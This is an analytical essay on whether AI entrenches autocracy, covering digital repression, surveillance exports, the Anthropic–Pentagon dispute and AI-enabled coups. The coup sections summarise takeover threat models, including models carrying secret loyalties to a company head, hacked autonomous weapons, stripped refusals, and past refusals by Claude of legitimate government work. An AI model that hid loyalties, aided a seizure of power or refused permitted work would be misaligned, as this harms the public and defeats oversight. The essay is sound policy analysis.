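In Bangladesh, the security forces did not save the government. Students began demonstrating in July 2024 against a rule that reserved many government jobs for the descendants of people who fought for independence. The government shut down the internet and imposed a curfew, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. The crackdown turned a dispute about jobs into a movement against Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for 15 years. On 5 August, crowds marched on the capital, the army declined to suppress them, and she fled to India.

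Hasina's government had the means to monitor its opponents. Frantz and colleagues' index ranked it 14th out of 89 regimes for digital repression. But by August, like Ceauşescu in 1989, it had enough information but too few soldiers willing to fire.

Syria's government, which ranked 19th, fell in a war. Rebels advanced from the north-west in late November 2024, and President Bashar al-Assad's army disintegrated. Russia and Iran, which had rescued him earlier, gave little help. The rebels reached Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow. Monitoring civilians' phones was of little use against an armed force based in territory the government did not control.

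Digital surveillance had been useful to Assad earlier in the war. In *Repression in the Digital Age*, Gohdes uses detailed data on Syria to argue that controlling the internet helps security forces use violence. Frantz and colleagues cite her finding that the Syrian government used more targeted violence where it could monitor the internet and more indiscriminate violence where it could not. This targeting may have helped the regime survive for some years, though it made no difference at the end.

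Tunisia's regime had the third-highest score for digital repression, yet an uprising removed it in 2011. The falls of these governments show that extensive digital repression is not enough to protect a ruler. They are weak evidence about AI, because the scores measure censorship, monitoring and shutdowns, not AI use specifically. Looking only at governments that fell also leaves out counterexamples, such as a government that survived because police found the organisers before a protest began.

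### Is protest in China rising or falling?

The research group Freedom House counted 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent in China in 2025, 44% more than in 2024, according to *China*, its bulletin for the last quarter of 2025. Carrozza and colleagues, one of whom leads this count, cite the increase as a reason to doubt that digital control works as well as people fear. They call the Chinese evidence "ambiguous" because surveillance may still be preventing some dissent.

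The count has since fallen. Freedom House recorded 948 events from July to September 2026, 33% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025 (吳賜山, 2026, *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*). If the earlier increase was evidence that AI surveillance was failing, this drop might be evidence that it has begun to work.

Freedom House attributes the fall to tighter censorship and thinks it may not reflect a real decline in protest. Its researchers find most of the events by searching Chinese social media, so they can miss a protest if censors delete the posts about it first. In an earlier check of 2,970 posts about protest on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, Freedom House found that two-thirds had disappeared. Tibetan Review quotes the project's research lead, Kevin Slaten, as saying that there are many more protests than his team records. If AI helps censors delete posts more quickly, the recorded number of protests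 could fall even if just as many people were protesting.

Workers led 44% of the protests in the third quarter of 2026, often over unpaid wages, and homeowners led another 27%. Many of these protesters want money from an employer or a developer, and surveillance doesn't resolve that grievance. A weak economy can therefore increase protest even while AI prevents some of it. So the growth in protests in 2025 does not contradict Beraja and colleagues, who found less unrest than there would otherwise have been, not a fall in total unrest.

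### Why nobody can yet measure the effect of language models

Language models have been in wide use only since the end of 2022, and regimes seldom fall. The data Frantz and colleagues used contained 41 collapses in 17 years, among roughly 60 autocracies at any one time. If 30 autocracies adopted language models at the start of 2023 and this halved their risk of collapse, about two of them would fall over four years, compared with four or five in a group of 30 that did not adopt them. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

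A standard statistical formula implies that a study would need about 65 collapses to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even an effect this large. At the rates above, observing that many would take roughly 40 years. Researchers who want an answer sooner will have to measure something that happens more often, such as local unrest or arrests, and then make a case for how much it matters to a regime's survival.

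Another difficulty for researchers is that governments do not adopt technology at random. A rich and well-organised regime can afford more of it, which makes the technology look more effective than it is. A regime may also buy it because it expects unrest, which makes it look less effective. Beraja and colleagues could partly solve this problem using the weather, because unrest varies from place to place within China. A language model in a national intelligence agency serves the whole country at once, so there may be no region without it to use as a comparison.

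Even the security services may not know how well their systems work. The political scientist Steven Feldstein says in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that separate agencies often fail to share data, which makes it harder to see how supposedly sophisticated AI performs. He calls for "realistic, empirical verification of capabilities".

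The effect may also differ between regimes. Carrozza and colleagues think AI adds less in China than in a country whose government is only now becoming authoritarian, because China already had neighbourhood committees, local police stations and Party officials watching people. A government that is newly turning authoritarian can buy in a few years what China took decades to build. If they are right, evidence from China could understate what AI does for newer autocrats. But a government without China's police and local officials may be unable to act on what its new system finds.

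### Watching officials and generals

Dictators have been removed more often by their own allies than by crowds, so AI might do more for a ruler if it protected him from those allies. But research on digital repression has mostly been about ordinary citizens, as Yoo and Moon (2025) note in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*. Their own study examines a different tool, the online disinformation that autocrats spread to counter challengers within the elite.

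China's leaders use digital tools to monitor their subordinates. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that censors often leave complaints about local corruption on Weibo so that the central government can see how local officials are performing. A language model could sort millions of these complaints by official and subject, which would make them much more useful. The Iranian units that used Claude also vetted candidates for official posts. Both examples involve finding corrupt or unsuitable officials. This is easier than discovering a plot, because citizens complain openly about a corrupt mayor, while plotters try to leave no trace.

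In one respect, AI is better suited to watching a small elite than a whole population, because a larger share of its warnings is likely to be right. Suppose ten of a country's 1,000 most senior officers are plotting against the ruler. A system that is 99% accurate would flag about ten plotters and ten loyal officers, so half of its warnings would be right, and the ruler's agents could easily investigate all 20. If the same system searched a million people for ten threats, only about one in a thousand of its warnings would be right.

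But mistakes about generals are more dangerous for a ruler than mistakes about ordinary citizens. If the ruler arrests ten loyal officers, their colleagues learn that loyalty will not protect them, and some may decide that a coup is the safer choice. A small group of plotters can also meet in person and leave their phones at home. An AI system might detect that several commanders had switched off their phones on the same evening, but they could have had an innocent reason, such as attending a wedding.

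Coups caused about a third of regime collapses between 1946 and 2000 but only about 9% between 2001 and 2017, according to Frantz and colleagues. Most of that decline came before governments had much AI, so a fall in the number of coups would not prove that AI was preventing them. Soldiers have since seized power in several African countries, including Mali in 2020 and again in 2021. Mali's military rulers now have a system that can produce a file on anyone with a mobile phone, including officers who might try to replace them.

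## Could present-day AI help someone seize power?

Mali's military rulers took power in a conventional coup in August 2020, when soldiers arrested the president. Their phone-monitoring platform came years later. AI that helps a sitting ruler would not necessarily help an outsider take over a country, because an outsider has no mobile network to tap and no police to act on what the AI finds. How much it could help him depends on what he already controls.

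### Three kinds of seizure

Officers who stage a military coup have to convince the rest of the army that they have won, because every other unit also has weapons. Plotters used to seize the radio station early for this reason. A faked video of the president resigning might now serve the same purpose with less effort, though the president could deny it within minutes and officers would telephone each other to check.

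An elected leader can instead stay in office and remove the checks on his power, such as the legislature, the courts and the press. Alberto Fujimori of Peru did this suddenly in April 1992, when he closed Congress and purged the judiciary with the army's support. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried in December 2024 by declaring martial law and sending troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted to lift martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him four months later. Other leaders take years, replacing officials and harassing opponents a few at a time.

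The people who control a leading AI company might also use its systems to take over a state. Nobody has tried this. They would start without an army or a legal claim to office, so AI would have to supply nearly everything they lacked.

Existing AI helps elected leaders most. They already have legal authority, a police force and the government's data, but they may lack enough loyal staff to misuse them.

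### The argument that AI removes the need for cooperation

The fullest case that AI makes it easier to seize power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. Like Amodei, they start from a ruler's dependence on people who can refuse his orders, but they include civil servants and ordinary workers as well as soldiers. This dependence spreads power through society, but a leader whose AI could do all these people's jobs would no longer need them. Strikes would also lose much of their force, because AI could replace the strikers.

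Forethought's argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one company might run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems were as efficient as the human brain. It also says the dangers it describes depend on AI "much more advanced" than the models of April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement needs checking for each mechanism Forethought proposes.

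**A workforce loyal to one person.** A leader could replace staff who might refuse an illegal order with AI that obeys him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize his instructions, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, and the AI takes over their work.

Current models can already do some of the work involved in seizing power. Suppose a president wants grounds to investigate 10,000 charities, newspapers and law firms that oppose him, and reviewing each one's records takes a lawyer 40 hours. The job would keep about 220 lawyers busy for a year. If each independently has a 1% chance of telling a journalist, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If a model does nine-tenths of the work and 22 lawyers do the rest, the chance falls to 20%. The consultant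 who built Mali's interception platform with Claude similarly had no team of engineers who might have objected.

A commercial model might refuse to help, but a customer can sometimes get refusals removed. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version for a legitimate purpose. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. A president with an illegitimate purpose could instead run an open-weight model whose restrictions someone had removed.

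**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system might appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. He could tell his company's AI to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and an army could eventually put models with this loyalty in charge of its weapons.

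By April 2025, researchers had trained models to conceal their aims, but Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. Adding it to a major model would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Newer models might hide their loyalties better and do more of that work themselves. But a secretly loyal model in an ordinary office could only do things like slant a summary, overlook a suspicious payment or leave a flaw in some software. Such acts might help a plotter who had troops, but a plotter without them would need AI that controlled weapons.

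If only a few people had access to the most capable AI, they could use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers, and their opponents would have nothing comparable. Such exclusive access has already occurred in a mild form. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, initially for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior US officials on it before letting anyone outside the company use it.

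Forethought has a much larger gap in mind. In one scenario, a small group hacks an army's autonomous weapons and turns them on the government, but in 2025 armies had too few such weapons for this to work. A large gap also depends on continued progress. If models stopped improving, other companies would catch up with the leader, and exclusive access would become less dangerous as existing models came into wider use.

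### Whose work AI can replace

| Who has to cooperate | What present-day AI can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Analyse intelligence, help plan operations, guide some drones | Occupying buildings, controlling streets, firing on crowds |
| Police | Identify and locate people, compile files | Making arrests, guarding prisoners |
| Civil servants | Read records, draft orders, choose cases to investigate | Inspections, signatures, services delivered in person |
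| Judges | Research the law, draft rulings | Giving a ruling legal force |
| Engineers | Write and maintain much of the software | Installing equipment, giving access to networks |

Officials obey a ruling because it comes from someone who holds judicial office, so a leader cannot replace judges just by using AI to write rulings. He has to appoint sympathetic judges, or intimidate or ignore the existing ones. AI might help him find gaps in the constitution, but somebody still has to accept his reading of it.

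Soldiers are the hardest people to replace with AI, although a plotter may not need many. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A deputy director of South Korea's intelligence service testified that, during Yoon's attempt, a general asked him to help track politicians whom the plotters wanted to arrest. Software could probably have done the tracking, but Yoon still needed soldiers to seize people, and his attempt failed because the troops at the National Assembly did not drag the lawmakers out.

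### What the US government can learn about its citizens

A leader who wanted to dismantle a democracy would inherit whatever surveillance his predecessors had built. In the United States, much of that surveillance relies on data that people give to companies. Apps, websites and credit bureaus pass information to brokers, who combine it into profiles and sell them to buyers that include the government. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two advocacy groups, described the government's purchases in a court brief supporting Anthropic, which they filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

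The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff need only the agency's own approval to search this data. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a program that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow a phone to other places it has been. Another supplier, X-Mode, paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app, and sold the data to military customers. Five defence agencies have also bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

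The ACLU and CDT argue that no federal statute bars agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence said in 2022 that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, but that smartphones have had the same effect.

Purchased location data can help identify a phone's owner even when it has no names attached, because a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday usually belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. A program can match this data to names far faster than an analyst can. The NSA lacked that speed, which hampered its mass collection. Ball recalls that the only success the NSA could show Congress was catching one donation of $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali terrorist group.

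Some agencies already use AI on data of this kind. According to the ACLU and CDT, Customs and Border Protection has a program that analyses drivers' journeys and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. The State Department uses AI to look for social media posts that express sympathy with terrorism. The groups were arguing for limits on surveillance, so they chose worrying examples, but they took many of the facts about purchases from the agencies' own letters and memos. Their warnings about what AI will do with the data are more speculative.

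### Immigration enforcement

Law enforcement was the Department of Homeland Security's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department's inventory lists 238 uses. Tech Policy Press's *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counts at least 23 that involve facial recognition or similar technology. Some are mundane, such as checking whether an applicant's photograph is suitable for an identity card, while others search pictures from the public internet for a match.

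Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also has a tool called ELITE, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It maps possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live. The address scores draw on data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. FedScoop reports that the tool uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants.

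Homeland Security decided that ELITE was not a "high-impact" use of AI, reasoning that its output is not the principal basis for decisions. The department promises that people will check the results. The ACLU doubts that such checks will last and thinks the inventory greatly understates what the tool can do. ICE is also acquiring another Palantir system, ImmigrationOS, to help it decide whom to deport first, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir*.

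The government could use a tool like ELITE against its critics with little new technology, because the map works the same way whatever list of names it displays. It is disputed whether anyone has begun to compile a list of critics. At a House hearing in March 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem watched a video in which an ICE officer said he would add someone to a "nice little database" and that the person would now be considered a domestic terrorist. She denied that the department was creating a database of protesters, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026). Even with a list, ICE has no general power to detain citizens for their opinions. A president who wanted to jail critics would need prosecutors to bring charges and judges to accept those charges.

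### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic fought over whether an AI company could refuse to let its models be used in such a system. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

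Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

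The department argued that elected leaders should decide how the military uses a lawful tool, and that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them for permission if it needed an exception to either restriction.

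Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses.

Amodei replied that mass surveillance can be legal only because the law has not kept up with AI, citing the purchase of Americans' movement and browsing records. Anthropic also told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular military operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

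Parnell and Amodei could both have been right, because they may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Intercepting Americans' phone calls in bulk without a warrant is generally illegal, but using a model to build profiles from purchased data may be legal. A contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude the interception but might permit the profiling, so the department's assurance did not resolve the disagreement.

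Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each action in a separate court. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and the wider bans, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The department remained free to choose another supplier. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract the day after the formal designation, writing "we are very close here".

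In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2-1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and took seriously the danger that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges had stressed how unpredictable AI is at a hearing in May.

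On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither decision settled whether the government may use AI to analyse the data it buys about Americans.

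### How much a company's refusal can prevent

Forethought recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts. It thinks a leader could not remove such rules on his own if the company enforced them technically. Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude, so it probably would not have known if the department had broken the restrictions.

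A government can also switch suppliers when an AI company refuses a request. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several companies so that no single one can plant a hidden loyalty throughout the armed forces. But having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one that refuses an abusive request.

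The department's objection to a private veto resembles Forethought's concern about AI companies. If a company could switch off an army's systems, its unelected chief executive would have power over that army. Lin's findings indicate that Anthropic did not have this power through Claude, but a supplier that ran the department's models on its own servers might have it.

### Courts, elections and armed men

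A sceptic would say that none of this brings a seizure of power much closer, because democracies still have courts, elections and, in the United States, powerful state governments. The Anthropic case partly supports this, since the company sued the president's administration and won in one court. But the appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. This gives leaders who want judges to defer to them a reason to call their actions a matter of national security.

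Elections remain a serious obstacle because an elected leader has to win them, rig them or cancel them. Chatbots can change opinions in experiments, but the Malaysian election platform apparently never reached real communities. American states also run their own elections, police forces and courts, which a president cannot simply take over. Federalism limits a president's use of force better than it protects residents' data. According to the ACLU and CDT, ICE has used state, local and commercial databases to profile millions of residents from their driving licences, number plates and utility bills.

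A government's opponents can use AI too. A newspaper can use it to search leaked documents, and a small legal charity can use it to prepare more court challenges. Forethought says that a small group would struggle to take over if everyone had the same capabilities. But a government can combine a model with tax records, border records and the power to arrest people, which its opponents may lack even if their model is equally good.

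The sceptic's best evidence is that armed men have usually decided whether a coup succeeds. Forethought itself says coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. No current model changes that, and in September 2026 Anthropic still held that AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

This is a strong objection to the idea that present-day AI could enable a sudden takeover, but it is weaker if a leader removes the checks on his power over several years. He may never give an order so shocking that soldiers have to decide whether to obey it. He mostly needs people to audit charities, review broadcasting licences and prepare prosecutions, and existing models can already do much of that work.

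## How do these tools spread, and can their supply be cut off?

A government can buy most of the surveillance technology it needs rather than develop it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies in 36 countries sold facial recognition and related AI to buyers in 136 countries between 2008 and 2021. Language models are even easier to get, since anyone can download good ones for free. Cutting off the supply would mean stopping both the sale of equipment and the copying of models.

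### The trade in surveillance AI

The same four economists who studied police purchases in China compiled a database of 1,636 export deals from company announcements and news reports. China had the most, with 250, and the United States had 215. Many Chinese deals were for "safe city" or "smart city" systems, which typically connect street cameras to recognition software and a control room. Huawei, for example, supplied one to Laos in 2015. China signed 158 smart-city deals, and Germany signed 124.

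Chinese companies sell more to autocracies and weak democracies than American companies do. The average country in that group signed 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while the average mature democracy signed 1.6 with Chinese suppliers and 2.4 with American ones. Chinese exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, showed no similar tilt towards less democratic countries. The difference between Chinese and American sales does not seem to come from American companies refusing to sell. Only three of the 23 in the database (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced a ban on such exports, and China's sales already leaned towards autocracies before the first of these bans in 2018.

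Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, they were seven to ten percentage points more likely to sign a deal with a Chinese supplier that year, though the estimate is barely statistically significant. Purchases did not rise before the unrest. The pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons rose at similar times.

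Elections became less free and fair in the countries that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest. One of the 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. With so few countries, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the technology caused this decline in election quality, because a ruler who is consolidating power may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Their findings are better evidence that threatened rulers want surveillance AI than that it keeps them in power.

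### Firewalls from Geedge Networks

Geedge Networks, a company in Beijing, sells foreign governments a system similar to the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites in China. Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018. In September 2025, more than 100,000 of its internal documents became public. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the documents, found contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify.

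Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) and Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) give approximate dates for the deployments.

| Buyer | Supplier | Date | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Geedge | From about 2019 | The company's first foreign government client |
| Ethiopia | Geedge | About 2021 | Used to detect and respond to unrest after war began in Tigray |
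| Pakistan | Sandvine, a Canadian company | 2018 | The first version of a national firewall |
| Pakistan | Geedge | 2023 | A more advanced replacement |
| Myanmar | Geedge | 2023 | Helped the military government block 55 apps |

Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, a device that telecom companies install to scan and filter a country's internet traffic. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) explains that the gateway relies on deep packet inspection, which examines the data passing through a network. This can reveal which app someone is using even if the content is encrypted. Security agencies can then use another program, Cyber Narrator, to search for people who use VPNs.

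Little of this requires a language model, but it makes language models more useful to a security service. For example, blocking Signal and WhatsApp, as Myanmar did, may push people onto apps whose messages the government can read.

Geedge's customers also depend on the company after the sale. Its staff update the systems remotely from China, so a government can receive features that Geedge first tested in places like Xinjiang. The company keeps a shared database of the VPN servers its customers have found, so if officials in one country discover a server, other countries can quickly block it too. Local officials decide which services to ban.

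The leak contains little about prices or contract terms, and no explicit orders from the Chinese state. Tong and Cai note that there was no direct evidence that Myanmar's government had used Geedge's technology to target individual activists.

### Pakistan after its Canadian supplier left

When a Western supplier withdraws, another company can take its place, as happened in Pakistan. Sandvine stopped supplying the country in 2023, which Global Voices attributes to pressure from US sanctions. Geedge began work there the same year. It built on the hardware Sandvine had left behind and made the country's firewall better at detecting and blocking VPNs.

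Amnesty International found that Pakistan's new firewall still used components from Western companies, including Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. Thales replied that its product only manages software licences and has nothing to do with surveillance. Niagara said it follows US export rules and does not know who ultimately uses its equipment, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*.

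Pakistan's separate phone-interception system came from the German company Utimaco and the Emirati company Datafusion. Amnesty's technologist Jurre van Bergen says the system lets the government spy on more than four million people at any time. When Amnesty asked the German and Canadian export authorities about these sales, both acknowledged the letter but did not answer the questions.

A government without Pakistan's close relations with China might have waited longer for a replacement. But China now makes most of what a surveillance system needs, so unless the Chinese government also restricts sales, Western restrictions will often change only who sells the equipment.

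### Refusals and account bans

AI companies can try to stop misuse of models that run on their own servers. In the cases that Anthropic reported, Claude refused some requests and complied with others, and it was less likely to refuse software work than overt requests to profile people. This gap will be hard to close, because a database of suspects needs much the same code as a database of customers, and a model that refused to write such code would be of little use to most programmers.

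Anthropic banned the accounts it found and shared information about them with other companies. Such sharing can help companies find misuse, as when a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its platform led Anthropic to the operator who was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

But a banned user can switch to an open-weight model. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that the company had seen this happen when its safeguards or bans caused users too much trouble. Mali's platform already ran on local models, so banning its builder did not stop it.

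A ban is more disruptive to someone who uses Claude every day to write dossiers, but a less capable model can also translate posts and fill in report templates. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the leading ones.

### Models that nobody can recall

A security service can keep a copy of an open-weight model on computers with no internet connection, where the developer cannot see what it does, change it or switch it off.

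Supply matters so much to the claim about entrenchment because the claim concerns only present-day AI. If the models that governments have already downloaded are good enough, restricting new ones will not take the capability away. A ministry could go on using its copy to read messages even if every company stopped developing AI tomorrow. Removing the capability would require finding and deleting every copy, including those held by the governments most determined to keep them.

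The rest of the system is less durable than the model. Chips fail and need replacing. A firewall becomes less effective as new VPN servers appear, and spyware stops working when phone makers fix the flaws it exploits. Companies that supply replacement parts and updates can therefore put pressure on a government that already has the model.

### Export controls on chips and models

The United States has tried to restrict the chips that run AI. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers chips in data centres abroad that customers use over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

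The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US government measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. On the earlier estimates, reading the messages of 25 million people would take about 167 chips. If those were H100s, a company could rent all of them and use less than a quarter of the limit.

Doing the same for 1.4 billion people would take about 9,300 chips, well above the limit. But China's security services could use chips inside China, including Chinese-made ones.

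The US government says it wants its rule on remote access to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from using foreign data centres to get around existing chip controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). If the rule works, it may slow the development of future Chinese models, including open-weight ones, but it will do little about the use of current models.

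The same rule formally abolished a US control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The control would not have helped here anyway, because it exempted open-weight models, as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

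China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

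China's draft export controls would ban some AI exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or "core government affairs". The bans might keep some of the Chinese state's own systems off the world market, though they are meant to protect China's secrets, not the citizens of other autocracies.

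China may become stricter about open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in July 2026 Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. But a stricter policy would apply only to later releases.

### Legal bans on use

Governments can also outlaw particular uses of AI, whoever supplies it. The European Union's AI Act has done this since February 2025. It bans building facial recognition databases by collecting images from the internet or security cameras, unless the collection targets particular people. It also bans systems that infer someone's political opinions from biometric data, such as faces or voices. Systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime are banned too.

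The Act has large exceptions for security. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Police may not generally use live facial recognition in public places, but a member state can allow it for finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority. The ban on live recognition does not cover searches of recorded footage, the method Belarus used to find protesters, although the Act regulates these searches too. The ban on inferring political opinions does not cover inferences from what people write, though other laws, such as data protection law, may restrict these.

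These rules can make it harder for a leader to turn a democracy's surveillance systems against his opponents, provided the courts remain independent. They offer little protection where a ruler controls the courts or can ignore them. In Mali, for example, the interception platform operated without the court orders required by law. The AI Act also does not stop a European company from selling a system abroad that it could not legally sell at home, because the Act covers AI sold or used within the EU.

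### What restrictions can still achieve

Restrictions can still make surveillance more expensive, especially if they force a government to use a worse model. On the earlier estimate, a country of 25 million people would need about 1,600 officers to follow up on the messages the model flagged. If a worse model flagged twice as many, the country would need 3,200. A rich police state could hire them, but a poor one might have to monitor fewer people.

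Restricting updates could have more effect than restricting the original sale. A firewall that stopped receiving new lists of VPN servers would gradually let more people through. Geedge has used licensing software to limit how long customers can run its products. This gives Geedge and the Chinese government power over these customers, but neither has shown any wish to use it to help dissidents.

Publicity can also help the people under surveillance. Amnesty traced several of Pakistan's suppliers through commercial trade records, which gives export authorities specific companies to investigate. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) examines the leaked code of the Tiangou gateway, and this kind of research could help VPN developers find ways past it. But other governments may try to copy the leaked software, as *Exporting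 the Great Firewall* warns.

Account bans can similarly make this work harder to track. Anthropic could describe the Malian and Chinese operations in detail because the operators used its servers. If banned operators switch to models on their own machines, Anthropic will have fewer cases to report, even if governments are doing more of this work.

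## Would an entrenched regime be an irreversible catastrophe?

Once a security service has downloaded a language model, nobody can recall it, but people can still remove the government that uses it. The most extreme fear about AI and autocracy is that removing such a government will one day be impossible. Whether that regime would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity it controlled and whether anyone could ever undo what it had done.

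### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Potential means everything people and their descendants could still achieve. Bostrom thought a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible but not an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover, though it might still wipe out the peoples it persecuted.

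*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later ranked disasters by scope and severity. Scope runs from a single person, through a region and the whole world, to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential catastrophe is crushing for nearly all future generations.

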